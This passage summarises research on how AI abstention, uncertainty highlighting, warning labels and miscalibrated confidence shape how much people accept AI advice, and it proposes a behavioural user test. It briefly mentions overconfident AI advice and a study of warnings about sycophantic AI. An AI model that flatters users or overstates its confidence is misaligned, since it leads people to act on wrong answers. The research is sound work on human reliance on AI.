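Abstaining on some decisions can change how people treat a system's other advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with AI advice. For one group, the system withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions, after explaining that it would advise only when this was likely to help. In the final two decisions, self-rated experts in this group switched to the recommended option 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for self-rated experts whose system always gave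 advice. For everyone else, the rate was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. All the advice was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether abstention also makes people accept more wrong advice.

Marking only the doubtful parts of an answer could also mislead readers. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that they may assume someone has checked the unmarked text, which may contain the model's most confident errors. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found a similar effect in a related setting, a survey of 1,354 people about news posts with images. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims that came with those images, but more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabeled, human-made ones. Research on fact-checking calls this the implied truth effect. According to *Do explanations increase the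 effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), labeling some verified items as true can reduce it.

Well-placed warnings can help people a great deal, but their form matters. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 26% of participants got a difficult task right when a model gave them unreliable facts without warning. Highlighting the low-confidence facts raised this to 53%. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Marking uncertain relations between facts made people check less themselves.

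Users are poor at noticing that a system is overconfident. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the people working with an overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. People in this group followed the AI's wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people whose AI was well calibrated. Experience alone doesn't correct this. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when they learned the right answers.

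A user test of a loop should measure what people do rather than how much they say they trust the system. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, found that explicit warnings lowered stated trust but had little effect on how much the AI influenced them. The test should use questions with known answers, give one group the loop's answers and another the model's answers without the loop, and count how many wrong answers each group acts on.
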